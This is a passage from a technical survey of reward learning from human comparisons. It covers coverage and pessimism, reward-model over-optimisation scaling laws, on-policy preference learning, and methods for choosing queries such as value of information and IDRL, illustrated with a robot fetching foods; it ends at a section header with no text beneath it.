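The theory in Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, explains how an estimate can converge while the policy stays bad. They assume Bradley-Terry answers and a reward $r = \eta^\top\phi$ with known features $\phi$ and bounded weights $\eta$. Let $x_i = \phi(A_i) - \phi(B_i)$ be the feature difference in query $i$. The covariance matrix of the compared differences is

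$$\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top,$$

and it defines a way to measure the error of the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\eta$ against the true weights $\eta^*$:

$$\|\hat\eta - \eta^*\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{(\hat\eta-\eta^*)^\top \Sigma\,(\hat\eta-\eta^*)} = \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(x_i^\top\hat\eta - x_i^\top\eta^*\big)^2}.$$

This is the root-mean-square error in the reward gap over the pairs that the respondent compared, so it is the natural counterpart of a regression learner's average error. Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

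$$\|\hat\eta-\eta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; \varepsilon_n = C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\kappa^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $B$ is the maximum length of the weight vector, $C$ is a constant, and $\kappa$ is the Fisher information of a comparison at a large reward gap. The small number $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible even if the queries never varied some combination of features. With a suitably small $\lambda$, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

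To see what this implies for a policy $\pi$, let $w_\pi$ be the average features of its behaviour minus those of some reference behaviour. The error in its predicted advantage over the reference is

$$\big|w_\pi^\top(\hat\eta - \eta^*)\big| \;\le\; \varepsilon_n\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\,w_\pi\big\|.$$

The factor that multiplies $\varepsilon_n$ measures coverage. It is large if the queries rarely varied the features that distinguish the policy from the reference. If each food has its own feature and the corn is the reference, the factor is 1.01 for bringing the apple and 32 for bringing any berry. Without a reference, features that all the options share could make the factor arbitrarily large. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

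They prove that a greedy policy, which maximises the estimated reward, can fail no matter how many comparisons the estimate uses. In one problem with four actions, the policy's expected regret is at least 0.1 for every $n > 1$, even though the estimate converges in the norm above.

Their remedy is to judge each policy by the lowest return that is consistent with the data:

$$\hat G_{\text{low}}(\pi) = w_\pi^\top\hat\eta - \varepsilon_n\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\,w_\pi\big\|.$$

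This approach is called *pessimism*. Suppose the robot limits its estimated gaps to 5 and subtracts 0.2, almost three standard errors, from the apple's lead. It must then subtract about 6.3 from each berry's lead. The apple scores 0.8, the corn 0 and the winning berry −1.3, so the robot brings the apple.

The proof is short. If the true weights lie within the error bound, the pessimistic estimate never exceeds a policy's true advantage, so it cannot overestimate the chosen policy. That policy also scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ does, and the estimate for $\pi^*$ is too low by at most twice its penalty. Therefore

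$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 2\,\varepsilon_n\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\,w_{\pi^*}\big\|.$$

The coverage condition requires this last factor to stay bounded. It concerns only the best policy, so the robot needs good data on the apple but not on every bad berry. In the four-action problem, the pessimistic policy's regret falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for problems with a given level of coverage, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

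The algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network. Zhu and colleagues list several approximations, including the common practice of penalising a language model for departing from its original behaviour.

### What about good options that nobody has tested?

Pessimism can reject good behaviour along with bad. If one of the berries were worth 5 to the person and won its single comparison, the pessimistic robot would still bring the apple, with a regret of 2. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the best policy would then be to bring that berry, and that policy has a coverage factor of 32.

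Whether pessimism hurts the robot depends on how common excellent berries are. An excellent berry, worth 5, beats the corn 95% of the time, and a berry worth 0 beats it 12% of the time, so one win multiplies the odds that a berry is excellent by 8. If one kind in 20 is excellent, a berry that has won has a 30% chance of being excellent. Its expected reward is 1.5, and the robot should bring the apple. If half the kinds are excellent, the expected reward is 4.4, and the robot should bring the berry. The berry and the apple have the same expected reward when about 16% of kinds are excellent. Pessimism is therefore wasteful only if a fair share of untested options are good. This may be true of meals from a trusted kitchen, but it seems less likely for the strange outputs that a powerful optimiser finds.

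Pessimism still gives a guarantee when the best policy has poor coverage. According to Zhu and colleagues, the regret bound also holds relative to any other policy, using that policy's coverage instead of the best policy's. The robot will therefore do nearly as well as the best policy that its data cover well.

The objection is strongest when the robot can still ask questions. It can avoid uncertain options when it acts and still ask about them, and Zhu and colleagues note that a learner could query the pairs whose feature differences are least covered by its past data. Ten more comparisons with the corn would settle the question of a single berry, because a worthless berry would win five or more of them only 0.4% of the time. If the robot can't ask more questions, or if testing an option is dangerous, pessimism has a drawback that better statistics can't remove.

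### Margin and connectivity

A developer usually collects comparisons before knowing which policy will result, so it helps to have a measure of the data as a whole. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that determine how easily a learner can rank pairs of options correctly. One is the *margin*, the difference in true reward between two options. A learner ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the gap is smaller than the margin. The other is the *connectivity* of the comparisons:

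$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb E_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{test options}}(f-g)},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are any two different reward functions that the learner considers and $\Delta f$ is the gap that $f$ gives to a pair. If connectivity is low, two reward functions can almost agree on every compared pair and still differ greatly on the options in the test. The bound on the mean squared error of the gaps is proportional to $1/\lambda_{\text{conn}}$.

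For a test that treats all 22 foods equally, the robot's data have a connectivity of about 0.02. If the robot had divided its 1,020 queries evenly among the same 21 pairs, connectivity would have been 1.05 and the bound about 49 times smaller. With linear rewards, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, so it depends on the worst-covered combination of features. Pessimism requires less coverage, because the data need to cover only the best policy.

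Pukdee and colleagues tested this on four public preference datasets. They trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each dataset, then evaluated all four models on the same test set, drawn from UltraFeedback and labeled by another reward model.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
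| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but beat both safety-focused datasets, probably because its comparisons were closer to those in the test. Connectivity does not fully explain the results, since PKU-SafeRLHF had the lowest connectivity and still did slightly better than HH-RLHF. The comparison also covers only four datasets, and the test measures ranking accuracy, not policy quality.

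Developers often build preference data by generating $N$ replies to a prompt and pairing the best with a random one or with the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger $N$ widens margins but reduces connectivity. Suppose each possible reply is rare, and the rejected reply is an independent draw from the same model. A reply better than 90% of the others then gets a learned reward that exceeds that of a reply better than 60% by

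$$(N-1)\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6},$$

which is 0.41 for $N=2$ and 6.1 for $N=16$. The person's preferences are the same in both cases. The ranking is correct, but the size of the gap comes from the sampling procedure, so a policy that has to weigh a risk of a bad reply against a chance of a very good one could get the balance wrong.

As $N$ grows, almost every comparison involves one of the very best replies, so the data contain little information about replies of middling quality. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, $N=2$ was up to 10 points more accurate than $N=8$, although larger values did better when pairs were scarce. With real prompts, small $N$ never overtook large $N$. There, 2,048 pairs at $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at $N=2$, with a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated replies. How these choices affect the final policy is still an open question.

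### Comparing what the current policy does

Coverage can also improve during training if the learner keeps asking about its current behaviour. A robot that brings an overrated berry will soon include that berry in its queries, and the person will correct the overestimate by preferring the apple 95% of the time. An underestimate is more persistent, because the robot may never again bring an excellent berry that lost its only comparison.

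Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without training a separate reward model. Their target is the policy with the best trade-off between reward and staying close to the original policy. Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance of the features of the replies that policy $\pi$ produces. The coverage number of $\pi$ is the smallest $C$ for which

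$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C\,V(\pi),$$

so that in every direction the target's features vary at most $C$ times as much as those in the data. A higher number means worse coverage.

A first batch of roughly $C$ comparisons is enough to move the policy into a region around the target where the coverage number is smaller. The next batch then tells the learner more per comparison, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches the limit set by the batch size. To estimate the policy's parameters to within $\varepsilon$, a learner that only compares replies from the original policy needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. One that samples from its current policy needs about

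$$\max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big),$$

where $R$ limits the size of the parameters. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these expressions give 1,000,000 and about 46,000. They leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of features, so only the contrast is meaningful.

The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry answers, a policy class that contains the target and is linear in known features, and a target that varies in every feature direction. It also assumes that coverage does not change too irregularly as the policy approaches the target. The first batch must still be large enough to compensate for the original policy's poor coverage, and $C$ can grow exponentially with $R$. Kim and colleagues propose avoiding this by drawing half of each batch from a fixed set of comparisons that minimises the worst-case uncertainty.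 Two rounds are then enough. Computing that set requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible replies to every prompt, which seems impractical for a language model.

In a test on summarisation, DPO with new comparisons each round kept improving over five rounds, while DPO that reused the first round's comparisons stopped improving early and then got worse. On general chat, three rounds with new comparisons raised the length-corrected win rate from 32.0% to 45.4%, compared with 41.3% for three passes over fixed data. Training with new comparisons also used more labels, which may explain part of the difference. The labels came from reward models instead of people.

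### Training a second policy on the same reward

Comparisons of a policy's current behaviour during training cover that policy's behaviour well, but not necessarily the behaviour of other policies. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing a learned reward function and using it to train a new policy from scratch. The respondents were simulated and followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the results do not depend on human inconsistency.

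McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of queries in a simulated running task called HalfCheetah, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With more training, the original policy achieved a higher true return, but new policies trained on its reward function achieved a lower one. They suggest that a better policy produces mostly good clips, so the data contain few comparisons between bad and mediocre behaviour. A new policy starts out bad and needs those comparisons to improve.

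A small grid world with two rooms shows the mechanism more clearly. The agent earns reward for staying in one room, so the original policies rarely left it, and the reward model had little data about the other room. Some of its predictions there were too high. With a single neural network as the reward model, many new policies did much worse than the originals, and some earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks reduced the overestimates because the networks made different errors, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about equally well with one network or five, so their performance did not reveal the problem.

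These are simple tasks, and McKinney and colleagues caution that the same remedies may not work at a larger scale. The longer training that caused failures in HalfCheetah had no clear effect in their grid worlds. Still, a good policy is weak evidence that the learner has found a good reward function, which matters if someone reuses the reward with a stronger optimiser.

### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of what happens as optimisation against a reward model increases. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and smaller proxy reward models learned from the labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning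 or by best-of-$n$ selection, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the original one, which for best-of-$n$ is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $D$ as its square root, the true (gold) reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = D(\alpha - \beta D), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = D(\alpha' - \beta'\ln D),$$

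with coefficients that depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and later fall, even as the predicted reward continues to rise. For best-of-$n$ the peak is at $D = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed that it predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Random error alone would not make the true reward fall. If the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, a reply predicted to be 4 units better than average is on average 2 units better. Selecting more strongly for predicted reward would still raise the true reward, but by less than predicted. Gao and colleagues conclude that other kinds of error must be involved. One is likely that the proxy is less accurate on the unusual replies that strong optimisation tends to select.

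Reward models trained on more comparisons led to higher true rewards and less over-optimisation, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. There was also weak evidence that reward models with equal prediction error on held-out comparisons were equally robust to optimisation, regardless of model size and amount of data. Prediction error is therefore still informative when the test comparisons resemble what the policy will produce, as they did here for moderate optimisation. Penalising KL divergence, as Zhu and colleagues' theory would support, had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the true reward at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

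Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO-style methods, and the reinforcement learning curve above fitted their win rates well.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the possible replies have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $s$, and a fraction $p$ of them suit any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can improve on the original's average reward by more than

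$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies. Every other reply keeps its prior average reward, so choosing it brings no expected gain, and the largest of $2M$ normal draws grows very slowly with $M$. If $p = 1$, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the limit from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can reach this order of improvement, and they recommend letting $K$ grow with $\ln(pM)$. With 10,000 comparisons and $p = 1\%$, the recommended divergence is about 5.3, roughly the same as from picking the best of 540 replies.

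In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak true reward rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which explained 95% to 99% of its variation and fitted far better than $M$ or $\sqrt M$. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted about as well. The theory assumes that the rewards of different replies are independent, so a comparison gives no information about similar replies, but real reward models depend on generalising between similar replies.

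Aouad and colleagues located each peak by measuring the gold reward at every level of optimisation. The predicted reward keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who has only people's answers would need to collect new comparisons of the optimised policy's replies to find the peak.

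## Which queries help to find a good policy?

Expected information gain weights every bit of information about the reward equally, but the choice of policy may depend on only a few of those bits. A learner with a limited number of queries needs to estimate how much each answer would improve its final policy.

### The value of an answer

The *value of information* of a query $q$ is the expected return of the best policy after the answer, minus the expected return of the best policy now:

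$$\text{VOI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[G(\pi) \mid c, q\big]\Big] - \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[G(\pi)\big].$$

The outer average in the first term runs over the possible answers $c$, weighted by how likely the learner thinks they are.

Suppose the robot can take a known route that returns 5 for certain, or a new route past a strange fruit. The new route returns 0 or 8, depending on whether the person likes the fruit, and the robot considers both equally likely. Without asking, it should take the known route, because the new one returns only 4 on average. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it takes the new route half the time, for an expected return of

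$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 5 = 6.5.$$

The question is worth 1.5. This is also the robot's expected regret before it asks, so no question could be worth more.

Now suppose both routes also pass a cherry that is worth either 0 or 100 to the person, with equal probability. A reliable answer about the cherry provides one bit of information, the same as an answer about the strange fruit. But the robot will collect the cherry whichever route it takes, so its expected return is 55 whether or not it asks, and the question is worth nothing. A learner that wanted an accurate reward model would still ask about the cherry first, because the answer would remove a variance of 2,500, compared with 16 for the strange fruit.

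A question is worth less when the answer is less reliable. If the person answers the question about the fruit correctly 73% of the time, a favourable answer raises the new route's expected return to 5.85, and the question is worth 0.42. At 60%, a favourable answer raises it only to 4.8, so the robot would take the known route whatever the person said, and one question is worth nothing. Two such questions are worth 0.14, because two favourable answers raise the expected return to 5.54, which is enough for the robot to switch to the new route.

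A learner that evaluates each question separately would therefore ask neither, even though each answer would provide about 0.03 bits of information. The same problem occurs in Boutilier's ring of outcomes.

### What does a question cost?

The value of information is in the same units as the reward, which the learner is trying to estimate. If the robot multiplied every reward by 10, the question about the fruit would be worth 15 instead of 1.5, but answering it would take the person just as long. To decide whether to ask, the robot has to express the reward and the person's time in the same units.

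The Bradley-Terry model sets the scale of the reward by how consistently a person chooses, so a reward gap of 1 means that they pick the better option 73% of the time. But a person who chooses consistently isn't necessarily willing to answer more questions.

An unknown scale can also distort the choice of policy. Suppose the respondent never makes a mistake, and the robot assigns equal probability to two reward functions, one that values the apple 1 more than the corn and one that values the corn 1 more than the apple. The two foods then have the same expected reward. Multiplying the second function by 100 would not change the answers it predicts, but it would make the corn's expected reward 49.5 higher than the apple's. The value of every question would change too.

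Chajewska and colleagues avoided the problem because their lotteries gave every utility function the same endpoints. On such a scale, a designer can set the penalty for asking a question at 0.02, as Boutilier did, but someone still has to choose that number.

Measuring the cost in bits, as in the stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues, doesn't remove the difficulty. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tests this rule with a lower cost for queries in which the two options differ mainly in one feature, since these may be easier to interpret. To set the overall level of the cost, the paper simulated 100 people, found the level that would have stopped each run once learning levelled off, and averaged these levels. The rule then achieved a nearly optimal total of information gain minus cost in all four test environments. But the calibration relied on simulated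 people whose true rewards were known. It also assumed that questions stop being worthwhile when learning levels off, which may not hold for a person who is in a hurry or whose decision is very important.

A robot could ask people how many more questions they would answer to get the apple instead of the corn. That would put time and reward on a common scale, but the robot would have to ask another question.

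The learner doesn't need this common scale just to rank possible questions if they all take about the same effort and its candidate reward functions use comparable units.

### Asking about the difference between two policies

Calculating the value of information exactly takes a lot of computation, since the learner would have to find a new best policy for every possible answer to every possible query. Lindner and colleagues propose information-directed reward learning (IDRL), which needs less computation. It chooses queries based on how much information they give about the difference in return between policies that might be best.

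They considered measuring information about which policy is best, but rejected this for two reasons. A program usually can't keep track of a probability for every possible policy. And if two policies have almost the same return, it hardly matters which is better, even if finding out would provide a full bit of information.

Their method starts with a probability distribution over reward functions and repeats these steps:

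1. Sample several reward functions from the current belief, and find the best policy for each. These are the candidate policies. This technique, called Thompson sampling, produces a policy about as often as the learner believes it to be the best.
2. Among all pairs of candidates, pick the two whose difference in return is most uncertain, as measured by entropy.
3. Ask the query whose answer is expected to provide the most information about that difference.
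4. Update the belief with the answer.

When the questions run out, the program optimises a policy for the average reward function under its final belief.

In the food-gathering example, only two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs ratings of only the apple and the corn to choose between them. A method designed to learn the whole reward function equally well would query all four foods.

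Sampling the candidates first matters because the second and third steps depend only on uncertainty. Suppose the strange fruit could make the new route return 0 or 4 instead of 0 or 8. The person's answer would still give a full bit about the difference in return, but the known route would be better either way. No sampled reward function would make the new route best, so it would never become a candidate and the robot wouldn't ask about it.

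### The calculation for Gaussian beliefs

When the belief about the rewards is a Gaussian process and each answer is a weighted sum of rewards plus normal noise, the program can carry out the second and third steps exactly. Let $f^\pi$ list how often policy $\pi$ is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is $G(\pi) = f^\pi \cdot r$, and the difference in return between two policies is $v \cdot r$, where $v = f^{\pi_1} - f^{\pi_2}$. If $S$ is the covariance matrix of the belief, the variance of this difference is $v^\top S v$. The second step picks the pair of policies for which this variance is largest.

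Let $x$ be the weights that a query puts on the rewards, and $s^2$ the noise variance. The formula for updating the covariance in linear regression shows how much the answer will reduce the variance of the difference:

$$\frac{(v^\top S x)^2}{s^2 + x^\top S x}.$$

The third step is to pick the query that makes this quantity as large as possible. A query scores zero if it is about something that both policies collect equally often, unless the reward for that thing is correlated with the reward for something they collect at different rates.

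Let the noise variance be 1, and let the robot's independent uncertainties about the cherry, the apple and the corn have variances of 9, 4 and 1:

| Query | Information about the reward | Reduction in the variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the cherry | 1.66 bits | 0 |
| Rate the apple | 1.16 bits | 3.2 |
| Rate the corn | 0.50 bits | 0.5 |

The difference between the two routes has a variance of 5. A learner that wants information about the whole reward function asks about the cherry first. IDRL asks about the apple and then the corn, which reduces the variance to 1.3. If the person could directly rate how much better the apple is than the corn, with the same noise, one answer would reduce the variance to 0.83.

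The robot's best next question depends on earlier answers, even with ordinary numerical ratings and known, constant noise. Each rating changes which policies are likely to be best, and therefore which differences between policies matter. If the robot only had to compare two fixed policies, it could plan all its questions in advance, as in linear regression.

Applying the formulas above to comparisons requires an approximation, and Lindner and colleagues use two. In their Gaussian process version, they assume that the probability of preferring one option rises linearly with the reward gap, which lets them treat each choice as a very noisy rating of the gap. For larger tasks, they train a neural network with the Bradley-Terry model, then approximate the uncertainty in its last layer with a normal distribution.

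### How well did it work?

Lindner and colleagues tested the method with simulated respondents. In random 10-by-10 grids with walls and 20 objects, it found better policies than the alternatives for the same number of queries, with both ratings and comparisons. It also did best in a driving simulator, but only slightly better than choosing queries by information gain about the reward.

A larger test used two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", which had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The learner could ask for 20 ratings of short clips. The table gives the regret of the resulting policies, with standard errors of at most 1:

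| How the learner chose its queries | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement on the highest rating so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

The other methods spread their queries over the whole corridor. IDRL first used clips near the starting point, then more distant ones as the learned policy began to travel further. Its policies were much better, though its reward model wasn't necessarily more accurate overall. Choosing queries by information gain about the reward did slightly worse here than choosing them at random, so careful selection may not help if it has the wrong objective.

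A separate toy problem shows why looking for the highest reward can also fail. The agent chooses between two paths and then wanders along the one it picked. Every state on the lower path has a reward of 0.8, while rewards on the upper path rise from 0.26 to 0.91 and average about 0.62. A learner that looks for the best state will concentrate on the upper path, although the lower path is the better choice.

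Results on eight standard simulated movement tasks were less consistent. With 1,400 comparisons, the neural network version learned faster on average than random choice or information gain about the reward. It was clearly better on Hopper, about the same on Walker2d, and worse than random choice on HalfCheetah. Part of its advantage may come from having more possible questions, since it also drew clips from the candidate policies. When Lindner and colleagues removed those clips, it did better on one task, Swimmer. They ran only five repetitions per task, so differences between individual tasks are uncertain.

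The method also needs much more computing. The corridor experiments took about 40 hours with frequent updates and 10 to 20 hours with a single update, compared with 2 to 3 hours for the simpler methods. The neural network version took about four times as long as its competitors. The extra computing may be worthwhile when an expert's time is expensive, but a developer who can buy thousands of cheap comparisons might do better to ask more questions.

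### Showing people whole policies

A learner can also make sure its questions are relevant to the decision by asking people to choose between complete policies. If the robot shows the person the known route and the new route, the cherry's reward cancels automatically, and a reliable choice is worth the full 1.5.

Suppose the person picks the best policy from a menu $M$ without error. Then the best menu to offer someone who will simply take what they choose is also the best menu to ask about, as Viappiani and Boutilier proved in 2010. The robot can use the policy the person picks, so its expected return after asking is at least $\mathbb{E}[\max_{\pi \in M} G(\pi)]$. If it would do better with other policies, then a menu of the policies it would use after each choice has an expected maximum return at least as high as the robot gets by asking about $M$. The robot can therefore look for a varied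 set of good options without calculating what it would do after each answer.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith also show people complete behaviours in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020), but choose them by how bad a mistake would be. They observe that very different weights in a reward function can lead to the same path. In a driving simulation, they sampled 3,000 random sets of weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values, so learning the weights more precisely would often not have changed the path.

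Their method considers pairs of paths, $P$ and $Q$, each of which is optimal for some set of weights that the answers so far allow. It calculates the regret of using $P$ if the person's weights make $Q$ best, and the regret of using $Q$ if they make $P$ best. It adds the two and multiplies by the probabilities of both sets of weights:

$$\text{score}(P, Q) = P(w_P)\,P(w_Q)\,\big[\text{regret}(P \text{ under } w_Q) + \text{regret}(Q \text{ under } w_P)\big].$$

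The person then compares the two paths in the pair with the highest score. Each path is bad for someone who wants the other, so these queries also tend to be easy to answer. In simulations by Wilde and colleagues, the method learned faster than a competing method and produced easier queries.

Wilde and colleagues work with costs instead of rewards and measure regret as the cost of the path used divided by the cost of the best path. This ratio depends on costs that don't affect the decision. If one path costs 2 and the other 1, the ratio is 2, but if both paths must also go through a tunnel that costs 100, it falls to 1.01. The ratio also makes little sense when rewards can be negative, so Lindner and colleagues used differences instead, at the suggestion of Wilde and colleagues. When Lindner and colleagues tested maximum regret on a driving task, it performed worse than the original paper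 had reported. They couldn't establish why, because the original code wasn't public.

### Choosing what counts as close enough

To calculate maximum regret, the learner must find an optimal behaviour for every reward function under consideration, which often takes a lot of computation. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal et al., 2024) lets the designer choose any measure $f(r, r')$ of how well two reward functions agree for the purpose at hand. Its acquisition function, the score by which a learner ranks possible queries, is the average agreement between two reward functions drawn at random from the belief after the answer. The idea is that the true reward function is probably among those in the belief, so if they all agree, the learner has probably found what it needs.

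Sampling from a new belief for every possible answer would be slow. Using Bayes' rule, they rewrite the score so that the program can reuse one set of samples from its current belief:

$$\text{score}(q) = \sum_{c} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{r,\,r'}\big[P(c \mid r, q)\,P(c \mid r', q)\,f(r, r')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[P(c \mid r, q)\big]}.$$

Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the person prefers apples or corn, or whether the cherry is worth 0 or 100, and considers all four combinations equally likely. Let $f$ be 0 if two reward functions rank the apple and corn routes in the same order, and −1 otherwise. Before any question, the average of $f$ is −0.5. A reliable answer about the cherry leaves two reward functions that disagree about the routes, so the average stays at −0.5. A reliable answer to "apple or corn?" raises it to 0, after which the robot has no reason to ask about the cherry. Expected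 information gain is a special case, in which $f$ is the log-probability of a reward function under the updated belief.

Ellis and colleagues tested three measures of agreement between reward functions. One measures whether two reward functions predict the same answers, and another measures whether they give similar relative weight to a set of behaviours. The third is EPIC, a published distance that ignores potential shaping and positive scaling. In each experiment, the learner asked its questions in one domain but needed the reward in another.

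One experiment used a simulated robot arm that feeds a patient. The learner asked about one model of arm to find the right position for the spoon, and the measures of agreement used behaviour from a different model. In another experiment, the learner acquired a notion of good writing from comparisons of comments on a veterinary forum and applied it to a philosophy forum. The respondents were simulated, and about 95% of their answers were correct. The new method beat information gain by up to 85% in these two experiments and an artificial one with 15 features.

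These tests measured how closely the learned reward matched the true reward in the new domain, not the return of a policy trained on the learned reward. Choosing a measure was also less straightforward than the theory suggests. In the writing experiment, the version designed to predict answers eventually did better on the behaviour-weighting measure than the version designed for that measure. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be because the questions were chosen one at a time.

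### Planning for the worst case

All the methods so far need a probability for each reward function. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use only the set $F$ of reward functions that the answers haven't ruled out. The learner picks the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest:

$$U(F) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{r \in F}\, \text{loss}(r, \pi).$$

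They call this quantity the uninformativeness of the data. It is a graded version of Skalse and colleagues' test for whether all remaining reward functions lead to the same result. If the apple is 0.01 better than the corn under one reward function and 0.01 worse under another, the data fail that test. But the robot can bring either food and lose at most 0.01, so another question is hardly worth asking.

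In an appendix, Lazzati and Metelli define the information gain of a query as the reduction in $U$. Since the answer isn't known in advance, the learner scores each query by its least helpful possible answer and picks the query with the highest score. A query scores zero if any possible answer would leave $U$ unchanged, however useful the other answers might be. The paper doesn't test this rule.

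The robot can limit its worst-case regret by choosing at random between the known route and the new one. If it takes the new route with probability 3/8, its expected regret is 1.875 whether or not the person likes the strange fruit. A reliable answer reduces this regret to zero. The first two columns of the table use the earlier examples. In the last column, the robot thinks there is only a 1% chance that the person likes the fruit.

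| Criterion | Strange fruit, 50% | Cherry, 50% | Strange fruit, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Value of information | 1.5 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Information about the difference in return (Lindner and colleagues) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Maximum regret, using differences (Wilde and colleagues) | 2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Average agreement, with regret as the measure (Ellis and colleagues) | 2 | 0 | 0.08 |
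| Reduction in worst-case regret (Lazzati and Metelli) | 1.875 | 0 | 1.875 |

Only plain information gain gives any weight to the cherry. The other criteria differ most in how they treat unlikely possibilities. If the chance were 1%, IDRL would usually not ask about the fruit, because five samples would have only a 5% chance of making the new route a candidate. The worst-case rule would give the question the same score as before.

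Neither response is always right. If the 1% comes from good data, the worst-case rule wastes questions on remote possibilities. If the 1% is a guess, or if a mistake would be disastrous, ignoring the possibility could be much worse than asking one unnecessary question. Another weakness of the worst-case rule is that it removes reward functions from the set based on people's answers, so a single wrong answer can eliminate the true one.

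### The connection with bandits

Like reward learning, a multi-armed bandit problem involves choosing measurements to help make a decision. The learner repeatedly picks one of several options and observes a noisy reward for it. A robot that asks for ratings of single foods has a harder task, because it must maximise the return of a whole policy, which it never observes directly.

Lindner and colleagues point out that two extensions of the bandit problem cover this case. In a *transductive linear bandit*, the learner looks for the best item in one set by measuring items in another. Each item is a vector, and its value is its dot product with an unknown vector that is the same for all items. In reward learning, the unknown vector holds the rewards of all the states, the learner chooses among the visit counts $f^\pi$ of the candidate policies, and it measures the query weights $x$. The two problems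 are identical when there are finitely many states, the set of candidates is fixed, and the answers are noisy weighted sums of rewards. RAGE, an existing algorithm for transductive linear bandits, allocates its measurements to reduce the largest uncertainty about the difference in value between any two items that could still be the best. IDRL does nearly the same but adjusts after every answer.

*Partial monitoring* covers problems in which observations give only indirect information about the reward. Researchers in that field had already used a criterion equivalent to the one in IDRL's third step. But they usually count the regret that builds up during learning, so their algorithms have to balance the information gained from an observation against the reward lost by making it. IDRL counts only the regret of the final policy, so its queries can include terrible behaviour without penalty,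 as long as the robot doesn't have to carry it out in the real world.

The exact match with these problems ends with Bradley-Terry comparisons, because the noise in each answer then depends on the unknown reward gap.

### When the environment changes

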